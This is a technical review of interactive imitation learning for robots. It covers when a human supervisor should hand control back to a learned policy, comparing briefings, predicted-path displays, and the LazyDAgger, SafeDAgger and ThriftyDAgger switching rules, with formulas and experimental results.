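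The drop is larger than a supervisor should normally expect, because the team kept only states of intermediate difficulty, from which a set of reference policies succeeded in 10% to 90% of trials. In a second simulator, policies that restarted from their own failures succeeded only 15% to 20% of the time, compared with 58% to 70% for other policies from the same states. Some of that gap comes from choosing states where the first policy had already failed. But a supervisor who hands back control near the point of failure is making much the same choice, so they should not count on the published rate.

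### Briefing a supervisor, and keeping the briefing current

A useful briefing would give the success rate and describe the usual failure for each stage of the task. A supervisor who knows that the robot grasps the can reliably but often stops before the refrigerator can tell how far to carry the can, which would not be clear from an overall success rate of 80%. Sheidlower and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report both common failures and the worst ones. Their participants rated failure descriptions as less useful than success rates, but those participants were deciding whether to let a robot attempt a whole task. Descriptions may be more valuable at a hand-back, where the supervisor already knows which stage the robot has reached. Some systems also learn to estimate the chance of success from the robot's current state.

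Retraining can make a briefing out of date even when the robot improves. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) retrained a policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model, a network that scores the robot's performance from camera images. In 120 trials on a real arm, success rose from 10.8% to 17.5%, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, up from 8.3%. Wrong-drawer errors rose from about 9% of all failures to about 29%. A supervisor with the old briefing would watch for a robot that fails to open anything, and could mistake a smoothly opening wrong drawer for progress.

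The change came from the reward model, which scored wrong-drawer attempts much higher than other failures. When the team trained the same policy on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, success rose to 20.0% and wrong-drawer errors stayed at 10.0%. So retraining doesn't always change how a robot fails, but people can't tell from the success rate alone whether it has.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, measured how updating an AI affects its users' performance. Players in an online game judged whether objects were defective, and could either accept an AI's advice or pay to work out the answer. They gradually learned which objects the AI got wrong. Halfway through, an update raised its accuracy from 80% to 85%. When the updated AI made mistakes on new kinds of object, players scored lower than they would have with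 the old one, because they had to relearn when to trust it.

Bansal and colleagues propose a compatibility score, the share of the old version's successes that the new version also gets right. Ta and Le ran all their policies from the same starting states, so their results allow the same calculation. UniVLA succeeded in 97 runs where OpenVLA failed, but failed in 22 of the 270 runs where OpenVLA succeeded. As a replacement for OpenVLA, UniVLA would therefore have a compatibility score of 92%, and the supervisor would most need to know about the 22 new failures.

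Engineers could compare two versions of one policy in the same way and update the briefing with any changes. This takes little effort with a good simulator. On a real arm, it could take hundreds of runs after every round of retraining, and in interactive imitation learning the next round may start before those runs finish.

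## Showing the supervisor the robot's predicted path

Software can query the robot's current policy, predict where the robot would go from its present state, and draw that path on the supervisor's screen, whereas a briefing describes earlier runs. In the user study in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), people decided when to step in mainly by watching for a robot that had stopped, slowed down or returned to areas it had already explored. The drawn path could help most while the supervisor is deciding when to hand back control, because those cues are missing while a person is driving the robot.

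Cai and colleagues built such a display into Predictive Preference Learning, a form of interactive imitation learning. They tested it mainly on a simulated car in heavy traffic. The policy receives 259 numbers describing the car and its surroundings and outputs one number for steering and one for acceleration.

### A new decision every second

The simulation has ten steps per second. At the start of each second:

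1. The policy proposes an action for the current state.
2. The software works out where the car would go if it repeated that action for ten steps.
3. The screen shows this path as a row of dots, green if it is safe and red if it leads to a collision.
4. The person decides whether to drive for the next second. If not, the policy drives, choosing a fresh action at every step.

The software then draws a new path from the car's current position, even if the person drove it there. Someone holding the controls can therefore see roughly what the policy would do if they let go now.

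An unsure supervisor can steer for another second and check the predicted path again. If the dots have turned from red to green, the extra steering has made it safer to hand back control, at least for the next second. A supervisor who hands back control wrongly can see the mistake in a new path about a second later, although the robot may crash before then.

Cai and colleagues told drivers to intervene only when the predicted path looked unsafe, illegal or different from what they wanted. This implies that a driver should hand control back once the path looks acceptable. The colours make the display partly a recommendation, because the software has already checked the path for collisions.

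### Several training examples from one correction

Suppose the car is drifting towards a parked van and the person steers left. Ordinary imitation learning records that action only for the states the car passes through. Because the person saw the danger early, the car never gets close to the van, so the policy has no examples of what to do there.

Predictive Preference Learning fills this gap with predicted states. At every step of an intervention, the software predicts the next L states the car would reach by repeating a_n, the action the policy would have taken. It then records that the person's action, a_h, is better than a_n in the current state and in each predicted state. With L = 4, each step of human driving produces five comparisons.

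Training adjusts the policy to reduce a loss for each comparison:

−log σ(β log π(a_h | s) − β log π(a_n | s))

Here π(a | s) is the probability density that the policy gives to action a in state s, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant set to 0.1. The loss shrinks as the policy makes the person's action more likely relative to its own. A second loss, −log π(a_h | s), trains the policy to copy the person in the states where the person actually drove.

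The comparisons get less reliable further ahead. Steering gently left is a good response when the van is some distance away, but a car about to hit it may need to brake hard. Cai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the gap between the policy's performance and the person's is at most of the order of

√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist.

The term ε measures how far training falls short of its objective, δ_pref how wrong the labels are, and δ_dist how much the states in the comparisons differ from those the policy visits. Looking further ahead lowers δ_dist by covering more of the risky states, but raises δ_pref. In the driving task, success improved as L rose from 2 to 4, then levelled off and eventually fell. The best setting used only the first 0.4 seconds of the predicted path for training, although the driver saw a full second.

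Even at that distance, the person's action is a better guide to what is preferable than to exactly what the policy should do. When the team trained a policy to copy a_h in the predicted states, without comparing it with a_n, it succeeded in only 36% of test drives, compared with 81% for the full method in the same tests.

### Where the improvement came from

With human drivers, the new method reached 76% success after 10,000 training steps, of which people drove 2,900. The best earlier method, Proxy Value Propagation, reached 46% with 4,900 steps of human driving. ThriftyDAgger, a robot-gated method, reached 45% with 3,200, so the new method's saving in human effort looks much smaller compared with ThriftyDAgger.

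These runs don't show how much the display contributed, because the training method changed too. Cai and colleagues did not test the new training with human drivers but without the display. They did compare training methods using a neural network in place of the person. This artificial expert took over for one second whenever the predicted path showed a crash, a departure from the road or very slow driving. It followed the same rule whichever method was training the policy.

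| Method, after 10,000 steps | Success with human expert | Human steps | Success with artificial expert | Expert steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive Preference Learning | 76% | 2,900 | 81% | 1,800 |
| Same, without the comparisons | not tested | not tested | 42% | 2,000 |
| Proxy Value Propagation | 46% | 4,900 | 56% | 2,500 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 45% | 3,200 | 49% | 2,900 |

The new method led by 30 percentage points with human drivers, and still led by 25 when every method used the same forecasts to decide on takeovers. Without the comparisons, it did no better than the older methods. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the training. The display may still have helped people choose better moments to hand back control, but the success rate of a finished policy doesn't measure that.

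The team also tested two tasks with a simulated robot arm, using only artificial experts. The new method succeeded 80% of the time at wiping a table, compared with 58% for the best alternative. At placing a metal ring over a peg, it succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 35%. No experiment used a physical robot.

### What a one-second path leaves out

The drawn path repeats one action, whereas the policy chooses a new action every tenth of a second. If the policy steers left to pass a van and would straighten up half a second later, the drawing shows the car continuing to turn, possibly off the road. If the policy is about to swerve, the drawing may show the car going straight. The problem could be worse for a robot arm, because one of the numbers in its action opens or closes the gripper. A forecast that repeats "move down with the gripper open" never shows the grasp.

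*SteerUMI* (2026) describes a display closer to what a supervisor needs. It projects several paths predicted by the current policy into the view of a person wearing a headset. The display is meant to help people record demonstrations that suit the policy, but it could also be useful before a hand-back. If the paths split around an object, the supervisor would know that the robot might pass on either side. If a policy predicts action chunks, software could draw the whole chunk instead of repeating its first step.

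Other traffic also makes the path harder to predict. A simulator can run the whole scene forward, but a real car can't. Cai and colleagues therefore tried a simple model of the car's own motion that treats all other vehicles as stationary. With the artificial expert, the policy's success rate fell only slightly, from 81% to 78%. The drawings might mislead a human supervisor more. A car in front doing 60 kilometres per hour moves about 17 metres in a second, so the model would place it about 17 metres too close at the end of the path and could predict a collision that won't happen.

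The team also added random errors to the predicted states. The new method still beat the others at driving and table wiping with errors up to 25% of the size of the state, and at the ring task with errors up to 12.5%. These runs, which again used artificial experts, show that the training tolerates a noisy predictor, but a person might not get much use from a path that jumps about. Random errors are also easier to average out than a consistent mistake, such as treating moving cars as parked.

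At 60 kilometres per hour, a car needs at least 17 metres to brake to a stop, so an obstacle that first appears at the end of even a perfect one-second path is already too close for braking alone. With a robot arm, the failure may come long after the path ends. For example, the soup-can robot's path just after the grasp would show the can rising smoothly, with no sign that the robot would later halt.

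*Guiding, not Driving* (2025) presents an interface for people who assist automated vehicles remotely. It shows the vehicle's predicted path and marks the obstacle that caused the call for help, so the operator can check whether the path clears the obstacle. The path covers a fixed time, so it gets longer as the vehicle speeds up.

### How well people read a predicted path

Five students took part in Cai and colleagues' human experiment. All had driving licences and experience of video games, and they practised until they had completed ten successful runs in a row. Cai and colleagues write that the display significantly reduces the mental burden of anticipating the policy, but they did not measure mental load in the experiment. The drivers had little time to study each path, because the full training run included 1,000 forecasts in 12 minutes, or about one every 0.7 seconds.

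An experiment by Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017), in *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, tested the effect of a path display without any learning by the robot. They asked 32 people to judge whether a robot arm would hit blocks on a table. Each person saw the same 14 movements in three ways:

- With no display, they watched the arm move and pressed a stop button if they expected a collision.
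- With a monitor, they saw a 3D model of the arm's future positions among the blocks and could change the viewpoint with a keyboard and mouse.
- With a headset, they saw the future positions overlaid on the real table and could walk around it.

People were right 60% of the time with no display, 66% with the monitor and 76% with the headset. The monitor was not significantly better than no display. The headset was significantly better than both, but everyone did the no-display version first, so practice may explain some of the headset's lead over no display. The team alternated the order of the monitor and the headset, so the comparison between those two is more reliable.

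This arm was easier to predict than a learned policy because its path was fixed in advance, the display showed that path exactly, and the blocks did not move. People with the headset still got about one movement in four wrong. The headset reduced their time by 7.4 seconds, or 62%, compared with the monitor, which implies that they took about 4.5 seconds per movement. That is much longer than the 0.7 seconds the student drivers had, although judging a whole arm movement in three dimensions is more work than checking a short path on a road.

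The headset's advantage may not hold for every task. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes a study by Diehl and colleagues in which people looked for mistakes in simulated robot movements. Participants made as many errors with augmented reality as with a screen, though they preferred augmented reality. A separate monitor is also a harder test than the driving simulator, which shows the dots in the picture people are already watching.

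In their own experiment, Habibian and colleagues had twelve people teach a robot arm to assemble a chair by stopping it and moving it to the correct position. The robot learned by HG-DAgger, and each person taught it under three conditions. In one, they saw only the arm itself. In another, a monitor also showed coloured balls at the positions the policy planned to reach, green where an ensemble of policies agreed and red where they did not. In the third, a headset showed the planned positions and a wristband squeezed when the arm approached an uncertain one.

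Without a display, people were wrong 35% of the time about which part of the task the robot was attempting. For example, one person moved the arm to the rightmost chair leg when it had been reaching for the leftmost. With either display, they were right every time. The robot also learned more accurately with the displays, and most accurately with the headset and wristband. On average, people still liked the monitor best, and several complained that the headset was heavy.

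This is better evidence for using a display at a hand-back than the driving results, because people saw where the current policy would move the robot and understood it correctly. But the experiment was small, and people can know which leg the robot will reach for without knowing whether it will manage to pick the leg up. Habibian and colleagues measured what people understood and how well the robot learned, but not how often the robot failed after people let go.

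Their review also gives a reason why people may be too optimistic when they hand control back. Someone who has just corrected a robot expects it not to make the same mistake again, but in methods that retrain only after a round of driving, the policy has not yet learned from that correction. A path drawn from the current policy could show that the robot is about to repeat the mistake.

Displays can affect people's behaviour in other ways. In *Mixed Reality as Communication Medium for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022), people assembling something alongside a robot had fewer collisions and were more willing to step in and help when they wore a headset, but they did not finish significantly faster. The robot followed a script, so there was little time to save.

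More information does not always make a display better. Habibian and colleagues cite a study by Dini and colleagues in which denser feedback made people more aware of the situation but took more mental effort. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in earlier research on automated cars. Showing the car's planned path increased passengers' trust, but showing the predicted paths of other road users increased their mental load. The one-second display treats traffic as stationary, and the obvious remedy, predicting and drawing the other vehicles' paths, could increase the supervisor's mental load in the same way.

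Displays of a car's uncertainty have had mixed effects on trust. In the studies that Colley and colleagues review, a simple human-like symbol increased trust, while abstract bars reduced it and led people to take control sooner. Either change could be useful if it brought trust closer to the car's real ability.

### Approving a whole plan

For some robots, a person can inspect a complete plan before the robot moves. *ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanović and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for robots that already have skills such as grasping and placing but need to learn where to use them. In one test, a robot arm followed instructions to put coloured bolts into numbered holes in a model engine. When the policy was uncertain, the screen showed the planned locations for picking up and placing the bolt.

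The operator could approve the plan, or reject it and mark the correct positions. The operator could also turn a wrong plan into a useful training example by relabeling it with an instruction it did fit. If the robot was told to move a red bolt but planned to move a yellow one, the operator could label the plan as the right response to a request for the yellow bolt.

Approving a plan in effect hands control back to the robot, which then carries out the whole movement in about 25 seconds. The operator can see which bolt and which hole the policy has chosen, which covers much more of the task than a one-second path does. The picture does not show whether the gripper will hold the bolt.

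The operator took 3.7 seconds on average to approve a plan and 7.0 seconds to mark the correct positions. With the robot's movement and other delays included, an approved plan took about 37 seconds and a corrected one about 40. The display therefore saved little time overall on this task, although it reduced the number of positions the operator had to mark. Luijkx and colleagues stress that such timings depend heavily on the task and the interface.

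The operator sees only some of the plans. The software requests approval when its uncertainty passes a threshold, and also at random 20% of the time. It adjusts the threshold to try to catch 90% of the plans that would fail. The other 10% go ahead unchecked. The random requests occasionally show the operator a wrong plan that the policy is confident about.

The method assumes that a person can tell in advance whether a plan will work, which Luijkx and colleagues acknowledge may not always be possible. In their simulated tests, a program judged each plan by carrying it out and then resetting the scene, which a human operator cannot do. They call for studies with participants to measure the mental load.

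*REALM* (2025) shows the person a flashing button instead of a predicted path. Its software generates 50 possible action sequences from the robot's policy to estimate what help the robot needs. When the estimate indicates that the robot can continue alone, the button flashes and the person can press it to hand back control. People using it had no predicted path to misread, but they also couldn't check whether the robot's confidence was justified. *REALM* suggests that future versions could let people take over when the robot is mistakenly confident.

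## LazyDAgger: handing back when human and robot agree

LazyDAgger, which Hoque and colleagues published in 2021, automatically decides when to return control to the robot, whereas a flashing button or a predicted path leaves that decision to the supervisor. During an intervention, the software compares each action the supervisor takes with the action the policy would have taken in the same state. When the two are close enough, it hands control back.

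### One prediction for both switches

LazyDAgger revises an earlier method, SafeDAgger. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used SafeDAgger to teach a neural network to drive in a racing simulator. The network's only input was the image from a front-facing camera. The expert it copied was a program that read the car's position and the distances to other cars directly from the simulator.

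Measuring the action discrepancy requires an action from the expert at every moment, even while the network is driving. To avoid this, Zhang and Cho trained a second network, a classifier, to predict whether the driving network's steering angle would differ from the expert's by more than 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1. The difference exceeded this limit in about a fifth of the initial training examples.

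At every time step, the expert drove if the classifier predicted a difference above the limit. Otherwise, the network drove. In the simulator, a network trained only on recordings of the expert drove the test tracks perfectly with this help, and the expert was in control 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic.

The same prediction determines when an intervention starts and when it ends. A program can take over for a single time step, a thirtieth of a second in this simulator, but a person can't do anything useful in that time. If the classifier wrongly predicts agreement for one step, the intervention ends before the supervisor has fixed the problem. If the prediction hovers around the limit, control switches back and forth between the robot and the supervisor.

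### Measured agreement and a stricter threshold

While the supervisor is in control, there is no need to predict what the supervisor would do. LazyDAgger therefore uses the classifier only for takeovers and measures the real discrepancy during an intervention:

1. While the robot is in control, the classifier predicts whether its action would differ from the supervisor's by more than a threshold β_H. If so, the supervisor takes over.
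2. At each step of the intervention, the supervisor chooses an action and the policy proposes one for the same state.
3. The software records the supervisor's action for training, adds a small random change to it, and carries out the result.
4. If the distance between the supervisor's action and the policy's is below a second threshold, β_R, the robot gets control back. Otherwise the supervisor continues.

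Hoque and colleagues recommend making β_R smaller than β_H, so that the robot has to match the supervisor more closely to regain control than to keep it. Engineers call this hysteresis. A thermostat that switched the heating on below 20 degrees and off above 20 would switch back and forth constantly, so a real one might switch on at 19 and off at 21. For two of the simulated robots in the LazyDAgger experiments, β_H was 0.5% of the largest possible discrepancy and β_R was 0.05%. A discrepancy of 0.2% would not trigger an intervention, but it would be too large to end one.

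The random changes to the supervisor's actions push the robot into slightly different states around the place where it had trouble, and the supervisor has to respond to each one. The training data then covers more of the states the robot might reach by itself.

This test uses the current policy, so it doesn't go out of date after retraining as a briefing does. It also requires no extra attention from the supervisor. But someone has to choose the thresholds, which Hoque and colleagues did by rerunning the experiments with different values. With a human supervisor, these repeated runs take up some of the time the method is meant to save.

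### What a switch costs

Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the supervisor as

B = L × C + D.

C is the number of switches in both directions, and D is the number of actions the supervisor takes. L is the time one switch takes, counted in human actions, including the time to stop other work, get to the controls and understand the situation.

In the paper's example, a supervisor who takes over ten times for two actions each makes 20 switches and performs 20 actions, so the burden is 20L + 20. A supervisor who takes over twice for ten actions each also performs 20 actions but makes only four switches, so the burden is 4L + 20. If a switch takes as long as five actions (L = 5), the first supervisor's burden is 120 units of time and the second's is 40.

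L depends heavily on how long an action lasts. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of how quickly drivers take over from automated cars, found average takeover times of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with a mean of 2.72. In a simulator with 30 actions per second, 2.72 seconds is about 80 actions. If one action is picking up a piece of cloth and dragging it across a table, the same delay may be shorter than a single action. The formula counts a hand-back the same as a takeover, though a hand-back may be quicker because the supervisor only has to return to other work.

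The formula also doesn't account for failure. A system that hands control back too early can have a low burden simply because it fails sooner, so the burden is only meaningful alongside the success rate.

### Folding cloth with a human supervisor

Hoque and colleagues tested the switching rules with a physical robot and a human supervisor. The robot had to smooth a crumpled square of cloth, line up its corners with a camera frame, and fold it into a triangle. It had learned from 20 demonstrations, and the team did not retrain it during the test. When the system asked for help, the supervisor clicked on a point in an overhead picture and dragged the mouse to show where to pull the cloth. Each trial lasted up to 15 actions.

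| Result over ten trials | Robot alone | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed the cloth | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Also aligned it | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Also folded it (success) | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Switches, both directions | none | 53 | 21 |
| Human actions | none | 34 | 43 |
| Robot actions | 119 | 108 | 47 |

The supervisor took about 1.3 actions per intervention with SafeDAgger and about 4.1 with LazyDAgger. SafeDAgger's interventions were often too short to get the cloth through the difficult alignment stage. In five of its eight failures, the trial ran out of actions while the robot was still making progress.

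LazyDAgger needed nine more human actions but saved 32 switches. The two burdens are equal when

53L + 34 = 21L + 43,

which gives L = 9/32, or about 0.28. LazyDAgger is therefore less work for the supervisor whenever a switch takes more than about a quarter of the time of one action. If a switch takes as long as an action, the totals are 87 units for SafeDAgger and 64 for LazyDAgger. Per successful fold, that is 43.5 units against 8.

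Ten trials per method is a small test, but chance alone would produce a gap as large as 8 against 2 only about 2% of the time. The trials don't test hysteresis, because the hand-back threshold equals the takeover threshold in the settings that Hoque and colleagues list for this experiment. They also added no noise to the supervisor's actions. The improvement must therefore have come mainly from measuring the discrepancy during an intervention instead of predicting it.

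### When the robot never asks for help

Both of LazyDAgger's failures happened at the folding stage, when the robot's action was very different from what the supervisor would have done but the classifier did not trigger a takeover. SafeDAgger had three failures of this kind. Both methods use the classifier to decide when the supervisor takes over, so a better hand-back rule does not prevent such failures.

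The robot never completed the alignment stage by itself, so the supervisor had very probably helped earlier in both of LazyDAgger's failed trials. If so, the software returned control to a robot that went on to fail, and did not call the supervisor again. A supervisor who has turned to other work may not notice the failure until the trial is over. Handing control back early is much safer if the system reliably calls the supervisor again when the robot needs help.

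Later methods have tried other signals for takeovers. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a general-purpose network that estimates from camera images how much of a task the robot has completed. The system calls for help when the estimate drops sharply or stops rising. With its best settings, it reached a balanced accuracy of at least 96% on each of four simulated tasks. Balanced accuracy here is the average of the share of failed runs in which the system called for help and the share of successful runs in which it did not.

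A progress estimate would be less useful for deciding when to hand back control. During an intervention, progress rises because the supervisor is doing the work, so the estimate doesn't show whether the policy could continue.

### Simulated robots with a program as supervisor

Hoque and colleagues also trained three simulated robots to walk or run. The supervisor was another program that had already learned the task by trial and error. Compared with SafeDAgger, LazyDAgger reduced the number of switches by 79% for HalfCheetah, 56% for Walker2D and 46% for Ant. The resulting policies performed at least as well.

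LazyDAgger switched control less often than SafeDAgger, but whether it meant less work for the supervisor depended on the task and on how long each switch took. With HalfCheetah, LazyDAgger was less work however quick the switch. With Walker2D, it was less work only if a switch took longer than 4.3 actions, and with Ant, only if it took longer than 7.6. In a simulated cloth-smoothing task, the break-even point was 1.5 actions. SafeDAgger could be the better choice for a supervisor who can switch almost instantly, although with Ant its smaller number of supervisor actions also produced a worse policy.

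Some of the reduction in switching may come from rarer takeovers rather than from the hand-back rule. The team set SafeDAgger's threshold so that it classed about 20% of the initial data as unsafe. They started LazyDAgger's takeover threshold at the same level and then raised it to make takeovers rarer, which reduces switching whatever rule is used to end an intervention.

The team also tested LazyDAgger with parts removed. Without the random changes to the supervisor's actions, the policies did worse for all three robots. When the classifier, instead of the measured discrepancy, decided when to hand back control, the policies did worse for two robots and about the same for Walker2D. That version also lacked the stricter threshold, so the test can't show whether the measured discrepancy or the threshold helped.

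In a separate experiment, the team tried nine combinations of thresholds for each robot. The results were not very sensitive to the hand-back threshold, although a stricter one tended to produce better policies and more work for the supervisor. These results and the cloth trials suggest that measuring the discrepancy matters more than hysteresis.

A robot can also match a program's actions more easily than a person's, because a program can choose the same action every time it is in the same state. A person may steer slightly left one time and slightly right the next. Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation*, argue that this inconsistency makes the discrepancy between the robot's action and a human expert's a noisy signal. Their method, RND-DAgger, instead measures how novel the states are, and hands control back after the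 robot has been in familiar states for a set number of steps in a row.

They compared RND-DAgger with a simplified LazyDAgger on three simulated tasks, again with programs as experts. In a racing game, LazyDAgger called the expert in 3,437 times and RND-DAgger 368 times. On HalfCheetah, LazyDAgger needed fewer takeovers, 312 against 708. In a maze, the counts were almost equal (1,238 and 1,214), but the policy trained with LazyDAgger reached its goal 58% of the time, compared with 72% for RND-DAgger.

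Biré and colleagues attribute LazyDAgger's good result with HalfCheetah to the consistency of the program it was copying. But the expert in the racing game was also a program, so human inconsistency cannot explain the bad result there. The problem may have been that the car had only four actions (forward, backward, left and right), so a slight change in its position could turn complete agreement into complete disagreement. A gap between two thresholds does little to prevent switching when agreement changes that abruptly.

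### Tests with people

LazyDAgger also did fairly well in a later study with human supervisors. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) asked ten people to supervise three simulated robot arms, each of which had to place a ring over a peg. The participants played a card-matching game when no robot needed help.

People intervened an average of 10.0 times per session with LazyDAgger and 22.1 times with SafeDAgger. They took a similar number of actions (220 and 234), but the robots completed more tasks with LazyDAgger (5.1 compared with 3.0). People also found LazyDAgger less frustrating. With SafeDAgger, they felt the robots kept asking for help in very similar states.

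The same people also tried HG-DAgger, in which they decided for themselves when to take control and when to hand it back. The robots completed 5.1 tasks, as many as with automatic switching, but people had to watch all three robots throughout and could not play the card game.

A test with one robot at a time was less favourable to LazyDAgger. After training on the same ring task, the LazyDAgger policy succeeded in 48 of 100 attempts alone, twice as many as the SafeDAgger policy. With a supervisor available, it succeeded in 11 of 20, barely better than its rate alone, while SafeDAgger succeeded in 17 of 20. When the supervisor decided both when to take control and when to hand it back, the robot succeeded in all 20.

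LazyDAgger's low score may come from failing to call the supervisor in time rather than from its hand-backs. Its takeover threshold in this test was almost twice SafeDAgger's (0.015 against 0.008). Its hand-back threshold was less than half of SafeDAgger's, which should have made it more cautious about returning control. The success rate doesn't separate the two kinds of mistake, but caution at the hand-back was clearly not enough to make the robot and supervisor reliable together.

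### Agreement is not a forecast

LazyDAgger hands control back after a single step of close agreement between the robot's policy and the supervisor, which is weak evidence that the robot will finish the task. If the two agreed at every remaining step, the robot would do what the supervisor would have done and would succeed whenever the supervisor would, but one step of agreement doesn't show that they will keep agreeing.

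With the soup-can robot, for example, the supervisor and the policy would both lift the can just after the grasp. The discrepancy would be close to zero, so the software would hand control back. A few seconds later, the robot would halt before reaching the refrigerator.

A policy can also agree with the supervisor by accident. In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) trained a policy to balance a simulated pendulum upright and mapped the states in which each of two rules would let it act. One rule used the discrepancy, and the other used the spread of an ensemble's outputs, a measure of novelty. They adjusted the thresholds so that both rules let the policy act in the same number of states.

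The novelty rule kept the policy close to states in the training data. The discrepancy rule also let the policy act in scattered, unfamiliar and often dangerous states where its output happened to match the expert's. LazyDAgger's stricter threshold would make such coincidences rarer but would not eliminate them.

How much a disagreement matters also depends on where the robot is. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque and colleagues point out that a large discrepancy may be harmless while a gripper moves through free space but unacceptable while it grasps an object. Menda and colleagues similarly point out that a single threshold is too strict far from danger and too lax close to it.

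In an invented example, the software hands control back when the policy's action and the supervisor's differ by less than 2 millimetres. While the arm crosses an empty table, the actions may differ by 5 millimetres without affecting the task, but the supervisor has to keep steering. When the arm is putting a peg into a hole with 1 millimetre of clearance, the actions differ by only 1.5 millimetres, so the software hands control back and the peg jams. A threshold of 0.5 millimetres would prevent the jam, but the supervisor would have to steer for longer everywhere else.

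The supervisor and the policy can also keep disagreeing when the robot would succeed, for example if they would grasp an object from opposite sides. The software may then never hand control back, as happened when Tang and Zhi tested an adapted LazyDAgger in 2026.

The discrepancy therefore does not give us either probability in the decision rule, p or p′. ThriftyDAgger keeps the agreement test but also requires a low estimated risk of failure before handing control back.

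## ThriftyDAgger: handing back when the robot is likely to succeed

In ThriftyDAgger, Hoque and colleagues train a neural network to estimate p, the robot's chance of success if the supervisor lets go now.

### Estimating the chance of success

The method assumes that software can recognise a finished task, such as a ring resting over a peg. Let g(s) be 1 if the task is complete in state s and 0 if it is not. The value of taking action a in state s is

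Q(s, a) = E[g(s₀) + γ g(s₁) + γ² g(s₂) + …].

Here s₀ is the current state, s₁ is the state one step later, and so on. E means the average over everything that could happen if the robot takes action a and then follows its own policy. The discount factor γ is slightly less than 1.

A run stops when the task is complete, so at most one term in the sum is above zero. The sum is γᴷ if the robot succeeds after K steps and zero if it never succeeds. Q is therefore the probability of success, with a small deduction for slow successes. Hoque and colleagues set γ to 0.9999 and allowed up to 175 steps per run in their main simulation. Even a certain success 175 steps away has a value of 0.983, so Q is close to p.

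The risk of a state is

risk(s) = 1 − Q(s, π(s)),

where π(s) is the action that the robot's policy would take there.

The network learns Q one step at a time. If the task is not yet complete, the value now equals γ times the average value at the next step. For a recorded step from s to s′, the training target is therefore

y = 1 if the task is complete in s, and otherwise y = γ Q̂(s′, π(s′)),

where Q̂ is the network's current estimate. Training reduces the error ½(Q̂(s, a) − y)². Suppose that closing the gripper leads to a firm grip half the time and a loose grip the other half. If the network currently gives these states values of 0.9 and 0.5, the average target is about 0.7, so the risk before closing the gripper is about 0.3.

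The target uses the action that the robot would take in the next state, even if the supervisor was in control there. Supervisors rescue many runs. If the software marked every state in a rescued run as a success, it would count the supervisor's successes as the robot's and overestimate the robot's chance of success just when the supervisor was about to hand back control.

This target makes failures harder to learn from, because the published formula never sets it to zero when a run fails. If the ring is stuck against the peg, the next state is almost the same as the current one. The target is then about 0.9999 times the existing estimate, so each update barely lowers the estimate. In practice, the network still marked a ring wedged against the peg as risky. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar step-by-step method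 but sets each run's final target to the recorded outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure.

### Risk in familiar states, novelty elsewhere

A network's estimates are unreliable in states far from its training data, so ThriftyDAgger also measures novelty. Using a method from EnsembleDAgger, by Menda and colleagues, it trains five policy networks on different random samples of the supervisor's actions and measures how much their outputs differ. The networks give similar outputs in familiar states, because they were all trained on similar examples, but their outputs tend to differ in unfamiliar ones.

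Suppose the five networks propose sideways movements of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 millimetres. The variance is 0.004. In another state they propose −4, −1, 2, 5 and 8 millimetres. The average is still 2, but the variance is 18. ThriftyDAgger calculates the variance for each component of the action and averages these variances to get the state's novelty.

EnsembleDAgger treats unfamiliar states as dangerous, assuming that the expert usually keeps well away from failure. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails at a bottleneck, where the expert must pass close to failure to do the task. Every successful demonstration of the ring task includes lowering the ring over the peg, so that state is familiar, but a small error there can ruin the attempt. ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate is meant to catch these cases.

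The software uses two tests for each switch:

- The supervisor takes over if novelty is above a threshold δ_H **or** risk is above a threshold β_H.
- The robot gets control back if the action discrepancy is below δ_R **and** risk is below β_R.

A novel state triggers a takeover whatever its estimated risk, because the estimate can't be trusted there. When deciding whether to hand control back, Hoque and colleagues treat the robot's agreement with the supervisor as a sign that the state is familiar. But Menda and colleagues' pendulum experiment showed that a policy can also agree with an expert by chance in an unfamiliar state. The published algorithm limits the harm from such chance agreement by repeating the takeover test before the robot's first action. If the next state is still novel, the supervisor stays in control.

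The agreement test also makes the risk estimate more reliable. The actions recorded during an intervention are the supervisor's, so if the robot proposes something very different, the network must estimate the result of an action that perhaps nobody has tried in that state. But a robot that would succeed by grasping from the other side still fails the test, however low its risk.

### Setting the thresholds from a budget

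The supervisor chooses a budget, the share of time steps at which the system may ask for help, instead of choosing thresholds by trial and error. With a budget of 1%, β_H is the 99th percentile of the risk in all states the robot has visited, and δ_H is the 99th percentile of their novelty. The hand-back threshold β_R is the median of the same risks, and δ_R is the average discrepancy in the states that the supervisor visited. The software recalculates the thresholds after each run.

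Suppose the 99th percentile of risk is 0.62 and the median is 0.20. A robot working in a familiar state with a risk of 0.35 keeps control. If the risk rises to 0.65, the supervisor takes over and starts to straighten the ring. When the risk falls back to 0.35, the supervisor stays in control, because 0.35 is still above 0.20. The robot gets control back when the risk falls to 0.18, if its action is also close to the supervisor's. At a risk of 0.35, then, whoever already has control keeps it, which is a form of hysteresis.

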